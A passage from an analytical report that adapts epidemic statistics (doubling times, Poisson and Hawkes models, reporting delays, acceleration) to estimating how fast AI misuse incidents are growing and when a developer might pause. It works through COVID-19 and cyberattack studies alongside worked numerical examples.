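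A developer can do a similar check using a separate count of reports from victims and police, but this check is weaker because the developer has no equivalent of a dozen national outbreaks.

### From weekly counts to a growth rate

The quickest method needs only two counts, C1 at time t1 and C2 at time t2:

doubling time = (t2 − t1) · ln 2 / ln(C2 / C1)

*Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues) applies this formula to the cumulative size of an epidemic, and it works equally well for incidence. But one unusual week at either end of the period can change the result completely.

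Fitting a line uses every week. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

ln N(t) = ln N0 + rt

which is a straight line with slope r. Suppose a developer records 9, 16, 18, 30 and 39 incidents in five successive weeks. The logarithms are 2.20, 2.77, 2.89, 3.40 and 3.66. The line that comes closest to these points, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared distances, has a slope of 0.356 per week. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.356, or 1.95 weeks, which is 13.6 days.

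This method has two faults when counts are small. It fails if any week has no incidents, because zero has no logarithm. It also gives every week equal weight, although small counts are noisier in relative terms. If incidents occur independently, a count with an average of 10 typically varies by about 3.2, or 32%, while a count with an average of 40 varies by about 6.3, or 16%.

Poisson regression corrects both faults. It assumes that each week's count varies randomly around a mean of exp(a + rt), following the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. It then finds the values of a and r that make the recorded counts most probable. The method can use weeks with zero incidents, and it gives larger counts more weight. For the same five weeks, it gives a growth rate of 0.347 per week and a doubling time of 14.0 days, with a 95% interval of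 about 10 to 24 days.

Real incidents are rarely independent. One fraud ring may open a dozen accounts, and one new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) may lead to many attempts in the same week. Negative binomial regression allows for this by adding a term to the variance:

variance = μ + μ² / k

where μ is the mean and a smaller k means stronger clustering. With a mean of 20 and k = 10, the variance is 20 + 400/10 = 60, three times the Poisson value. A similar method, quasi-Poisson regression, simply multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant. Neither usually changes the estimated growth rate much, but both can widen the interval considerably. A developer can't reliably estimate the amount of clustering from five weeks of data, so it needs a longer record from a period without much growth.

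The choice of weeks matters as much as the choice of regression. Pellis and colleagues found their estimates highly sensitive to it, so they applied one rule to all countries, starting once a country had recorded 20 cases in total and using the next nine days, with small adjustments for Denmark and Romania. A developer should also fix its rule beforehand. If it waits for an alarming week and then picks a starting point that makes the rise look steep, it will overestimate growth. It will also overestimate growth if it watches many categories and analyses only the one that jumped. If a developer tracks seven kinds of misuse, each steady at an average of five independent incidents a week, there is a one-in-five chance in any given week that at least one will reach 10 or more.

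Fitting a straight line also assumes that the growth rate is constant. Pellis and colleagues ran a second analysis with a generalised additive model, which replaces the line with a smooth curve and penalises unnecessary bends. The slope of the curve on a given day is that day's growth rate, and ln 2 divided by the slope is the doubling time. The model also corrects for the day of the week, because laboratories report fewer cases at weekends. In Italy, the doubling time of confirmed cases lengthened from just over three days in late February to about four in early March. A single line through both periods would have averaged the two growth rates and hidden the slowdown.

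For a developer with 10 or 20 incidents a week, a flexible curve would probably follow noise. It is also least certain at the latest point, which the developer most wants to know about, because there is no later data to constrain it. A straight line fitted over a fixed number of weeks is a better start.

### Incidents that are not yet in the records

The latest counts are usually too low because some recent incidents have not been recorded yet. Li's chart of Wuhan cases by date of illness falls after 8 January 2020, although the epidemic was still growing. Patients who had just fallen ill had not yet seen a doctor or received a test result.

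The same delay can make misuse look flat when it is doubling. Suppose a developer's investigators identify 50% of incidents in the week they occur, 80% by the end of the next week, and all of them by the end of the week after that. If 20, 28 and 40 incidents occur in three successive weeks, the records at the end of the third week will show about 20, 22 and 20.

| Week | Incidents that occurred | Share identified so far | Recorded | Recorded ÷ share |
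|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 80% | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 |

To correct the count, the developer uses older incidents to estimate how long identification usually takes, then divides each recent count by the share of incidents it expects to have found by now. *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China* describes a more elaborate version, which estimates the missing recent cases statistically. The data covered 145 patients outside Hubei who had been in Wuhan, and the delay between illness and report averaged 5.7 days. After the correction, the estimated doubling time was 5.3 days, with an interval of 4.3 to 6.7 days.

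The corrected figure of 40 for the latest week is an estimate from 20 records, so it has the relative error of a count of 20. The correction also fails if the delay changes. In Sanche's data, the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from 5.5 days to 1.5 after 18 January, as people learned of the danger. If a developer hires more investigators and they find 80% of incidents in the first week, they would record 32 of 40 real incidents, and dividing by the old 50% would give 64.

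Wu's team took the cautious alternative of ignoring the last seven days of data, because 46 of 55 exported cases had been confirmed within a week of the patient falling ill. A developer that drops its last week or two of data avoids the correction but learns of any growth a week or two later.

### Combining several estimates

When several analysts reach different growth rates, one option is to average them. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, did this carefully for seven studies of Wuhan that appeared online between 23 and 26 January 2020. Most of the studies reported only a reproduction number, so the team converted each one into a growth rate, using that study's own assumptions about the time between one infection and the next. They then treated the seven growth rates as draws from a common distribution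 and estimated its mean and spread, giving more weight to the studies with narrower intervals.

The pooled growth rate was 0.17 per day, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.25. That corresponds to a doubling time of about four days, with an interval of roughly 2.8 to 5.8. When Park's team converted the result back into a reproduction number, the interval was wider than in all but one of the individual studies. Most of the studies had reported intervals too narrow for the information available. Read and colleagues, for instance, first estimated a reproduction number of 3.8, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.0, and revised it to 3.11 within days.

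Pooling has a limit that Park and colleagues acknowledge. The seven studies used much the same Wuhan data, and adding an eighth would have narrowed the pooled interval without adding any information about the epidemic. Pooling also cannot remove an error that all the studies share. Five analysts studying one incident log can usefully show a developer how much its answer depends on their methods, but they add no data to the log.

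### Why cumulative counts give false precision

Muniz-Rodriguez's interval for the doubling time in Hubei, 2.4 to 2.6 days, is the narrowest of the Chinese estimates, but it is misleading. When the team started the analysis from 31 December instead of 20 January, the doubling time rose to 4.1 days, a change about eight times the width of the interval.

The cumulative count is part of the cause. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors in the data points are independent, but an error in one running total carries over into all the later ones. Adding up the counts also smooths out fluctuations, so the points lie close to the fitted curve and the noise looks smaller than it is.

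King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested how fitting a model to running totals instead of weekly counts affects its estimates. They simulated outbreaks with a known reproduction number, 500 at each of three noise levels, and fitted the same model to both kinds of data. Both gave estimates that were about right on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

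The mistake was common. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares published intervals for Ebola's reproduction number, and the typical interval was about 85% narrower in studies that used cumulative counts.

Cumulative counts can also bias the growth rate if the record begins when the developer starts counting. The five weekly counts of 9, 16, 18, 30 and 39 add up to running totals of 9, 25, 43, 73 and 112. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these totals gives a doubling time of 7.9 days, compared with about 14 for the weekly counts. The totals start from zero, so they grow quickly at first even if misuse is steady. A developer can avoid both problems by fitting weekly counts.

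### When 20 incidents become 40

Suppose a developer records 20 misuse incidents one month and 40 the next. The obvious estimate is a doubling time of one month, but both counts are subject to chance. For independent incidents, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/20 + 1/40) = 0.27

The logarithm of the ratio is ln 2, or 0.69. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.16 to 1.23. Dividing ln 2 by each end gives a doubling time between 0.6 and 4.4 months. The developer can be fairly sure that misuse is growing, but over a year it would multiply by about 6.5 at the slow end and by more than a million at the fast end.

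Clustering adds to this uncertainty. If each offender opens three accounts and the developer counts accounts, the variance is three times the Poisson value. The 20 and 40 accounts then represent only about 7 and 13 offenders. Counting offenders instead would show how small the sample is, but it wouldn't add evidence. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, to 0.47, and the interval for the logarithm becomes −0.24 to 1.62. This includes zero, so the data are compatible with no growth or even a slow decline.

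The second premise concerns weekly counts, which give the developer more data as the weeks pass. The table shows what Poisson regression would give for 10 incidents a week doubling every 14 days if every count fell on the curve.

| Weeks of data | Latest weekly count | 95% interval for the doubling time | The same, with three times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 7 days to no growth | 5 days to no growth |
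| 4 | 28 | 9 to 37 days | 7 days to no growth |
| 5 | 40 | 10 to 24 days | 8 to 47 days |
| 6 | 57 | 11 to 20 days | 9 to 27 days |

The premise as stated is therefore slightly too optimistic. When weekly incidents have risen from 10 to 20, the developer can't yet tell a 14-day doubling time from no growth. It needs one more week if incidents are independent and two more if they cluster this strongly, by which time it is recording 40 a week. That wait may be acceptable, but real counts will scatter around the curve, and late reports would add to the delay.

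A developer with a long, steady record can detect a change sooner. If a year of data shows that independent incidents average 10 a week, a week with 20 or more is surprising, because chance alone would produce one about once in five and a half years. If the variance is three times as large, however, chance would produce such a week about three times a year. Even when a single high week shows that something has changed, the developer can't tell from it how fast misuse is growing.

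### Growth in public AI counts

The AI Incident Database has the longest public record, but even its yearly totals are uncertain. Depending on who counted and when, published totals include 233 and 276 incidents for 2024, and 346 and 362 for 2025. Going from 233 to 362 implies a doubling time of 1.6 years, while going from 276 to 346 implies 3.1 years. Chance widens the range further. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.1 to 2.5 years for the first pair and 1.8 to 10 years for the second.

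Some of the disagreement may arise because the counts were made on different dates. Editors keep adding older incidents, so a year's total continues to rise after the year ends. Comparing a late count for 2024 with an early count for 2025 would make growth look too slow, and the reverse would make it look too fast. A fair comparison uses totals taken the same length of time after each year ends.

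These totals cover much besides misuse and are too coarse to time a pause. Misuse that doubled every 14 days could grow 64-fold within a quarter, long before anyone published the next total.

Japan's figures for 2026 have the opposite problem, with large counts but too few dates. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access per month in the spring, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 reports to about 52, an increase of at least 7.8-fold, or roughly three doublings.

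Chance can't plausibly explain a rise of this size. Some clustering is likely, because a break-in at one software supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. But even if clustering made the variance ten times the Poisson value, the lower end of the 95% interval would still be a nearly five-fold increase.

The speed of growth depends on what happened between the spring and October. If reports grew steadily from mid-April, three doublings in about 176 days mean a doubling time of at most 59 days. If they stayed at the spring level until 1 September and then began to rise, the same three doublings took about 37 days, or about 12 days each. If one campaign caused a sudden jump at the start of October, there was no steady doubling time. Weekly figures for August and September would largely settle which of these happened. The article's figure of some 260 million individuals whose personal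 data leaked in about half a year can't help, because it is a cumulative total.

It is also unclear how many of the breaches count as AI misuse. Nippon.com describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) reports only a belief that attackers had begun to use AI. If AI played a part in a constant share of breaches, AI-assisted breaches grew as fast as the total. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, they grew about 39-fold instead of eight-fold, and their doubling time since April was about 33 days instead of 59. The uncertainty is greater for any one developer, because the totals don't show which models the attackers used.

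## The transmission rate and whether misuse spreads from case to case

The argument's third premise is that misuse will keep growing unless the developer acts. An epidemic usually keeps growing early on if nobody intervenes, because infected people infect others. But misuse can also rise for reasons unrelated to earlier incidents, such as a growing number of users, and some of these causes are short-lived.

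### The basic epidemic model

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, give its equations, which in slightly different notation are

dS/dt = −β · S · X / P

dX/dt = β · S · X / P − γ · X

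where S is the number of susceptible people, X the number infected, and P the whole population. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infected person infects per day while everyone else is susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, is the proportion of infected people who recover or die each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/P is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dX/dt = (β − γ) · X, which gives a growth rate of r = β − γ. The reproduction number, R, is the transmission rate multiplied by the average length of an infection, or β/γ. Epidemiologists write it as R0 when the whole population is susceptible. If each infected person infects 0.43 others a day and stays infectious for an average of five days, then γ is 0.2, the growth rate is 0.23 per day, and each case causes an average of 2.15 more.

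Early in an outbreak, researchers rarely know enough about a disease to calculate R this way. As *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains, they usually derive it from the growth rate and the generation interval, which is the time between when a person is infected and when they infect someone else.

### From growth rate to reproduction number

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, set out the general method. Today's new infections come from people who caught the disease at various times in the past. In a growing epidemic, fewer people were catching it a days ago than today, by a factor of exp(−ra). Adding up the contributions from every past day gives

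1/R = the average of exp(−ra) over all generation intervals a

If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, as they do in the SIR model, this reduces to R = 1 + rT, where T is the mean interval. If every interval has the same length, it becomes R = exp(rT). With r = 0.23 per day and a mean of five days, R is about 2.2 for exponential intervals and 3.2 for equal ones. Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that equal intervals always give the highest R for a given growth rate and mean. When intervals vary, some people pass the disease on early and those infections spread sooner, so the epidemic can grow as fast with fewer infections per person.

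The choice of formula matters little when the generation interval is short compared with the doubling time. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, with a growth rate of 0.20 per day and a mean interval of 2.85 days, the two formulas give an R of 1.57 and 1.77. For hepatitis C, with a growth rate of 0.096 per year and a mean interval of about 20 years, they give 2.9 and 6.8.

*COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) shows how wide the gap can be in practice. Dropkin fitted a line to the logarithm of deaths in England and Wales from 18 to 24 March 2020 and found a growth rate of 0.254 per day, with a standard error of 0.004. That error is probably too small, because independent daily counts would stay so close to a line only at around 2,000 deaths a day, far more than occurred that week. But the growth rate is close to the 0.24 that Pellis and colleagues found for Britain.

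From this growth rate, Dropkin obtained an R0 of 6.94, more than twice the British government's figure of 3.11. The model has separate transmission rates for patients with mild, severe and critical illness, and a single growth rate can't determine all three, so the result depends partly on what the researcher assumes about them. Eight sets of assumptions gave values from 6.8 to 11.06 with the same growth rate. The higher values probably come from assigning more transmission to severely ill patients, who infect others later in their illness. A mean generation interval of five days would have given an R0 between 2.3 and 3.6.

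Any error in the growth rate also causes an error in R. *Insights from early mathematical models of 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease (COVID-19) dynamics* (Rabajante, 2020) describes a study of China in January 2020 that estimated R0 at 5.71 if the share of cases reported had stayed constant, 3.58 if it had doubled, and 2.24 if it had risen eight-fold.

Nobody has measured a generation interval for AI misuse. One person might copy another's method within hours or after several months. If incidents double every 14 days, a mean interval of two days implies an R of about 1.1, while a mean of 30 days implies an R between 2.5 and 4.4.

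### Which measure is the better guide

Pellis and colleagues favour the growth rate, r, for deciding when to intervene. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, take a more qualified position. The reproduction number, R, is above 1 exactly when r is above zero, so both show whether an epidemic is growing. But the growth rate is more robust. In a simulated epidemic based on Ebola, assuming a generation interval a third too short distorted the estimates of R but left the growth rate mostly stable.

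The growth rate also depends on assumptions, because someone has to choose how to smooth the case counts. Parag and colleagues show that calculating R amounts to smoothing the counts with the generation interval. If that interval is right, R is more informative, because it gives both the growth rate and the share of transmission that a government has to prevent to stop growth, 1 − 1/R. With an R of 2.15, that share is just over half. Parag and colleagues recommend publishing both R and the growth rate, together with the current number of cases.

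For misuse, the growth rate is a better measure than the reproduction number, R. If R could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4, stopping growth would require preventing between 9% and 77% of transmission, a range too wide to plan with. If incidents don't cause one another, there is no transmission to prevent, and R has no meaning.

### What could make misuse grow

The simplest cause of rising incidents is a growing number of users. In that case, no incident causes another, and the number of incidents per user stays flat. A service that doubles its users in a year is growing too slowly to explain misuse that doubles every 14 days, which is 26 times as fast. Misusers may arrive faster than other customers, however, so the share of incidents involving new accounts is worth checking.

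A more capable model can also increase misuse without one incident leading to the next, by making existing crimes easier or new ones possible. Misuse rises after the release and levels off once misusers have switched to the new model. A developer that releases a model in stages can compare users who already have it with those still waiting. If misuse rises only in the first group, the new model is the likely cause. Several releases a few months apart would produce a series of step increases, which can look like steady growth in quarterly totals.

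Misuse spreads most like an infection when someone passes on a way around a safeguard, or reads about a successful fraud and tries the same thing. Evidence of this would be a series of incidents in which people with some connection to each other used the same distinctive method, in a plausible order. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites research by Surette, who concluded that copycat crime is more common in property crime and other offences committed for practical ends, where the media supply usable instructions, than in expressive violence. That makes imitation fairly plausible for fraud and hacking.

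A misuse technique can spread without a chain of transmission. If everyone who learns it teaches two more people, the number of misusers multiplies, but if 500 people read the same online post and teach nobody, misuse jumps and then stops growing once they have all tried it. Incident counts from the first week may look the same in both cases.

Better detection can also look like contagion. Investigators who find one incident often search for similar ones, so discoveries cluster. A developer can limit this error by analysing when incidents occurred rather than when they were found, and by marking those found through follow-up searches.

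Reports of misuse can rise for several reasons at once. OpenAI gave three reasons for the rise in its child-exploitation reports in 2025, and none involves one incident leading to another.

### Separating triggered incidents from the background

A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, estimates from the dates of incidents how many of them earlier incidents triggered. It assumes that the rate of incidents at time t is

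rate(t) = μ + the sum of n · h(t − ti) over all earlier incidents

where μ is the background rate of spontaneous incidents and ti is the time of each earlier one. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of incidents that one incident directly triggers, and the function h describes how that effect fades with time.

If n is below 1, every burst dies out, and one spontaneous incident leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) incidents, including itself. If n is above 1, incidents grow exponentially. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that when an incident's effect on later ones fades exponentially, n = 1 + rT, where T is the average delay before a triggered incident, or "memory time". The same formula links R to r in the SIR model.

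Researchers have applied both kinds of model to computer crime, according to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026). In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) fitted a Hawkes process to 2,528 attacks in 2021 from Hackmageddon, a public database of cyberattacks. With a constant background rate, each attack appeared to trigger an average of 0.61 others, a figure called the branching ratio. But a newly published software vulnerability can also prompt several attacks without any of them causing another. When the team added vulnerability publication dates from the US National Vulnerability Database to the model, the estimated branching ratio fell to 0.36. The estimated total number of attacks per untriggered attack, counting itself, fell from about 2.6 to 1.6.

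In a simulation with a true branching ratio of 0.71, the same omission of external events raised the estimate to 1.04, which wrongly implies that attacks would keep multiplying. Including the events gave an estimate of 0.69.

The figure of 0.36 is also uncertain. The national database added almost 18,000 vulnerabilities in 2021, but a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has only about 1% as many for that year. Using the shorter list gave a branching ratio of 0.56. The long list may fit better partly because it and the attacks both follow some other pattern, such as the working week. The fitted memory times are also only 13 to 16 hours, which seems short for attackers to learn from one another. Some of the remaining clusters are probably single campaigns against several targets.

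### Contagion or a shared trend

Research on mass shootings has the same difficulty. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) let the background rate change over time. They estimated that each US mass killing with firearms led to 0.30 more (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56), and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. They found no significant contagion for shootings with at most three deaths, which are more frequent.

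*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* uses 477 shootings from one of the same sources, assumes a constant background rate, and estimates that each shooting triggers an average of 0.90 more, only 0.20 of them within two weeks. The paper attributes the higher estimate to a more flexible treatment of long delays. However, a slow change in the background rate would also look like contagion with long delays, and the paper acknowledges that a constant rate may oversimplify the trend in another of its datasets.

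Researchers still disagree about whether mass killings are contagious. Lankford and Tomek found no clustering beyond chance, while *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* argues that their method was less sensitive.

Letting the background rate vary doesn't fully solve the problem. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that a constant or overly smooth background inflates the branching ratio in financial data. But *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors in a chain* (2020) shows that a model can't separate contagion from outside changes that happen as fast as the contagion or faster. If people copy a technique over several weeks, and the developer changes its models or detectors every few weeks, we can't tell from the incident dates alone whether the copying or the developer's changes caused a rise.

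Sornette's simulations indicate how much data a developer would need. If misuse doubles every 14 days and the memory time is one week, the branching ratio is 1.35, one of the values Sornette tested. Four weeks of growth were enough to show that the ratio was above 1 in 45% of simulations, and eight weeks were enough in 88%. Those simulations used favourable conditions, with the memory time and the dates of the growth known in advance. In a separate test, the dates had to be estimated. The method misclassified an outside surge as self-sustaining growth in 34% of simulations when the assumed memory time was twice the true one, compared with 4% when it was correct.

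When the memory time is unknown, a developer can estimate the growth rate from a short record, but not the branching ratio. A Hawkes process then adds little to a line fitted to weekly counts. The method is more useful when other evidence provides the memory time. For the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, Sornette took the time between successive cases from earlier research and estimated that the first patient had infected 27.5 people, while contact tracing had found 26. The nearest equivalent for misuse would be evidence of who learned a technique from whom.

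### Bans, patches and the supply of misusers

If misuse does spread, it spreads through offenders who share a technique. Their victims usually pass on nothing, whereas the victims of a disease are also its carriers. The "infected" group in an SIR model of misuse would therefore be the people currently using a technique and teaching it to others.

Banning an account resembles recovery because it removes an active misuser, but a banned person, unlike a recovered patient, can resume by opening another account. Suppose each misuser teaches 0.15 others a day and the developer bans misusers after 10 days on average. If none of them return, β is 0.15, γ is 0.10, and misuse grows at a rate of 0.05 per day, doubling every 14 days. Banning them within 6.7 days on average would stop the growth. If half of them return at once, misuse doubles every seven days under the original policy, and the developer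 has to ban accounts within 3.3 days on average to stop the growth.

Patching a safeguard resembles immunity but works much faster, because a developer that hosts its own model can block a technique for every user at once instead of one person at a time. Ordinary software is slower to fix because each customer has to install the update. Boumezoued and colleagues counted 30 attacks that exploited a single flaw in the software component Log4j, and victims were still appearing more than six months after the first attacks. However, a patch to an AI model is narrower than most immunity. It may miss a slightly altered version of the technique it blocks, so misusers can become "susceptible" again within days.

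The third part of the analogy, a limited supply of susceptible people, fits worst. In the SIR model, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.15 stops growing once about 53% of the population has caught the disease, because too few people are left to infect. A misuser, however, can try again immediately after a failure, and a program can make thousands of attempts. The number of people with a motive, their money and the number of potential victims are all limited, but nobody knows these limits. Past incident counts therefore can't show when growth will slow or how high the count will go.

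### How far ahead a developer can project

Even when scientists understood how the disease spread, long forecasts could fail badly. Rabajante cites a model that used data from before 25 January 2020 to predict a total of 8,042 infections in China. By 8 February, the country had confirmed 34,611. Forecasting one day ahead was much easier. Chen and colleagues' forecasts mostly had errors below 3%, except on 12 February, when Hubei changed its case definition.

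The cause of growth in misuse matters more as the forecast gets longer. If weekly incidents have risen from 10 to 40 in four weeks, four possible causes would lead to very different numbers in later weeks.

| What is behind the rise | In 2 weeks | In 4 weeks | In 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread from person to person, still doubling every 14 days | 80 | 160 | 2,560 |
| A steady addition of 7.5 incidents a week | 55 | 70 | 130 |
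| A new model that misusers have finished adopting | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A widely read post whose effect halves each week | 18 | 12 | 10 |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest after two weeks and 256 times the lowest after twelve. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range further. Five weeks of data give an interval of 10 to 24 days for the doubling time. Even if exponential growth continues, that interval implies between 60 and 106 incidents a week after two weeks, and between about 450 and 13,500 after twelve.

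When the cause is unknown, a developer should therefore project no more than about one doubling time ahead and repeat the estimate every week. In this example, it can plan for the possibility of 80 incidents a week in two weeks, but it can't treat 2,560 as a forecast, so the third premise is too strong as it stands.

A developer that identifies the cause of rising misuse can forecast it further ahead. If misuse has grown in step with the number of users for months, the developer can reasonably use a forecast of new sign-ups to predict misuse over the next quarter. If many incidents share one technique, the developer can block it and compare those incidents with the rest. A fall only in incidents that used the technique would show that it was sustaining them, but the developer would still need evidence of who taught whom to show that they were spreading from person to person.

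## Acceleration as a signal to act

If misuse doubles every 14 days, its growth rate is the same in week 10 as in week 2, so a developer can't use the rate alone to choose which week to pause. Acceleration is an ambiguous signal, although a rise that is speeding up seems to require immediate action. Researchers use the word for three different things, and one can increase while another decreases.

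### Three meanings of acceleration

Acceleration most often means that incidence is rising, so each week brings more new incidents than the last. It can also mean that the growth rate is rising, so the doubling time gets shorter. Some French researchers use the term when cases rise faster than the number of tests.

Suppose a developer records 20, 28 and 40 misuse incidents in three successive weeks. The weekly increase rises from 8 to 12, but the growth rate barely changes, from ln(28/20) = 0.34 per week to ln(40/28) = 0.36. The developer would also need to know how many sessions it reviewed each week to tell whether incidents rose faster than the effort to find them.

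The Indian epidemic of 2020 shows how far these meanings can diverge. *Estimating the Impact of Daily Weather on the Temporal Pattern of COVID-19* (Gupta, Pradhan and Abdul Maulud, 2020) uses both "growth rate" and "acceleration" for the amount by which daily new cases rose from one day to the next. This was about 5 in March, 49 in April, 113 in the first 20 days of May, and 249 from then until 4 June. Adding up these increases gives roughly 150 new cases a day at the end of March, 1,600 at the end of April and 3,900 on 20 May, which implies that the doubling time lengthened from about nine days in April to about 16 in May. Daily new cases were therefore rising by larger amounts while their proportional growth rate fell. Cases were also rising faster than tests, since the share of positive results went from 3.5% in March to 5.7% in May and early June.

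"Deceleration" is just as ambiguous. *Reproduction ratio and growth rates* (Aguiar, Van-Dierdonck and Stollenwerk, 2020) uses it for a growth rate below zero, when incidence is falling. The word could also describe India in May, when growth had slowed but cases were still doubling.

### Why exponential growth always accelerates

When incidence grows exponentially, its rate of increase is

dN/dt = r · N

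As long as r is above zero, incidence rises by more each week because the increase is proportional to incidence. The weekly increase has the same doubling time as incidence. Incidence therefore accelerates from the start of growth rather than from some later date.

A developer could still decide to act once the weekly increase reaches, say, 20 incidents. That happens at about 68 incidents a week if the doubling time is 14 days, and at 40 if it is 7 days. The rule is therefore a limit on weekly incidents that is lower when growth is faster. That may be sensible, but the developer has to choose the figure of 20, because it can't be derived from the growth curve.

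A rising growth rate would be more informative, because forecasts based on past growth would then be too low. The rate can rise just because a count mixes different kinds of misuse. Suppose a developer records 18 phishing incidents every week, plus a new kind of fraud that starts at 2 a week and doubles weekly. The weekly totals are 20, 22, 26, 34 and 50, and their growth rate climbs from 0.10 to 0.39 per week, although neither kind of misuse is growing faster than before. Counting the fraud separately would reveal the problem earlier, but the developer would get more false alarms if it watched many categories.

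### The point of greatest acceleration

Growth that eventually levels off does have a distinctive date. The standard example is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the cumulative count. If F is the final total and x is the share of it reached so far, then

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where r is the early growth rate and m is the time at which incidence peaks. The share x grows at a rate of r · x(1 − x). Differentiating the cumulative count once gives incidence, and differentiating it again gives the speed at which incidence rises:

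incidence = F · r · x(1 − x)

acceleration = F · r² · x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

Acceleration is greatest where the slope of x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) is zero, which means

1 − 6x + 6x² = 0

The smaller solution is x = (3 − √3)/6, or 0.211. (The larger one, 0.789, is where incidence falls fastest.) Acceleration therefore peaks when about 21% of all incidents have happened. To find the time, note that x/(1 − x) = exp(r(t − m)), so

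t − m = ln(0.211 / 0.789) / r = −1.317 / r

With an early doubling time of 14 days, the point of greatest acceleration comes almost 27 days before incidence peaks. Weekly incidents have by then reached two-thirds of their maximum, but 79% of all incidents are still to come, so a developer that recognised this point could prevent a great deal. The growth rate of incidence, r(1 − 2x), has been falling from the start and is by then down to 58% of its initial value.

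A developer can't tell when the incident count has reached 21% of the final total without knowing that total. Early on, x is so small that 1 − x is nearly 1, and the logistic curve looks exponential whatever the value of F. The only other way to find the point of maximum acceleration is to wait until acceleration has clearly fallen.

Different models give different answers, so solving this would require knowing which one to trust. The same derivation puts the greatest acceleration of the Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve, at about 7% of the final total. If a developer has recorded 1,000 incidents when acceleration peaks, the logistic curve implies a final total of about 4,700 and the Gompertz curve about 13,700. According to *Novel Indicator to Ascertain the Status and Trend of COVID-19 Spread*, the Chinese epidemic most likely followed a Gompertz curve rather than exponential growth,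 even at an early stage. The paper's reference date for China is 26 January 2020, three days after the Wuhan lockdown, so control measures may explain some of the early slowing. There is even less reason to trust one curve over another for misuse, because nobody knows its limits.

Deaths in Italy provide a test of the logistic formula. *Explainable death toll motion modeling* puts the peak acceleration in deaths on the 22nd day after the first death and the peak in daily deaths 13 days later, on the 35th. With a doubling time of three days, close to the European average in March 2020, the formula gives a gap of less than six days. It assumes that only the epidemic's natural slowing affects the curve, but Italy was tightening its restrictions throughout. Anyone who correctly identified the 22nd day and applied the formula would have expected the peak in daily deaths a week too early.

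### Sorting an epidemic into stages

*Growth Rate and Acceleration Analysis of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Utsunomiya, Utsunomiya and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that tracks acceleration without assuming a particular curve. It fits a straight line to the cumulative count over a short window of at least seven days. The slope is the number of new cases per day, which the paper calls the growth rate and this report calls incidence. A second line, fitted to those slopes, gives acceleration in cases per day per day. A statistical classifier then assigns each stretch of the epidemic to one of five stages: lagging (few cases), exponential (rising incidence), deceleration (falling incidence), stationary (almost no new cases) or linear (steady incidence).

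The team applied the tool to 3.7 million cases worldwide up to 8 May 2020. After governments restricted movement, acceleration typically began to fall within a week and incidence within about two weeks. Spain declared a state of emergency on 14 March. Acceleration there started to decline on 22 March and incidence on 31 March. In data from 62 countries, all eight types of restriction were associated with falling acceleration.

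This is weaker evidence for the restrictions than it seems. On a logistic curve, acceleration falls before incidence peaks even if nobody intervenes. The team's exponential stage runs up to that peak, so a restriction introduced partway through would often precede a fall in acceleration whether or not it worked.

The tool also suits national epidemics better than small counts. By default, it treats acceleration of less than 5 cases per day per day as zero. If misuse doubled every 14 days, a developer would be recording about 700 incidents a week before the tool showed any acceleration. Users can lower this cutoff, which the team chose by trial and error, but doing so lets in more noise. The tool leaves out acceleration for at least the last three days, because estimates at the end of the curve are poor. In tests on 50,000 simulated Gompertz curves, it estimated acceleration less accurately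 than incidence, and the team doesn't mention adding random noise to those curves.

### The cost in noise

The counts of 20, 28 and 40 show how quickly noise overwhelms acceleration. Subtracting one count from another adds their variances, which are about 20 and 40 for independent incidents, so the rise from 20 to 40 has a standard error of

√(20 + 40) = 7.7

A rise of 20 is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. To find out whether the weekly rise is itself getting larger, the developer needs the second difference, which is the latest rise minus the one before:

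(40 − 28) − (28 − 20) = 40 − 2 · 28 + 20 = 4

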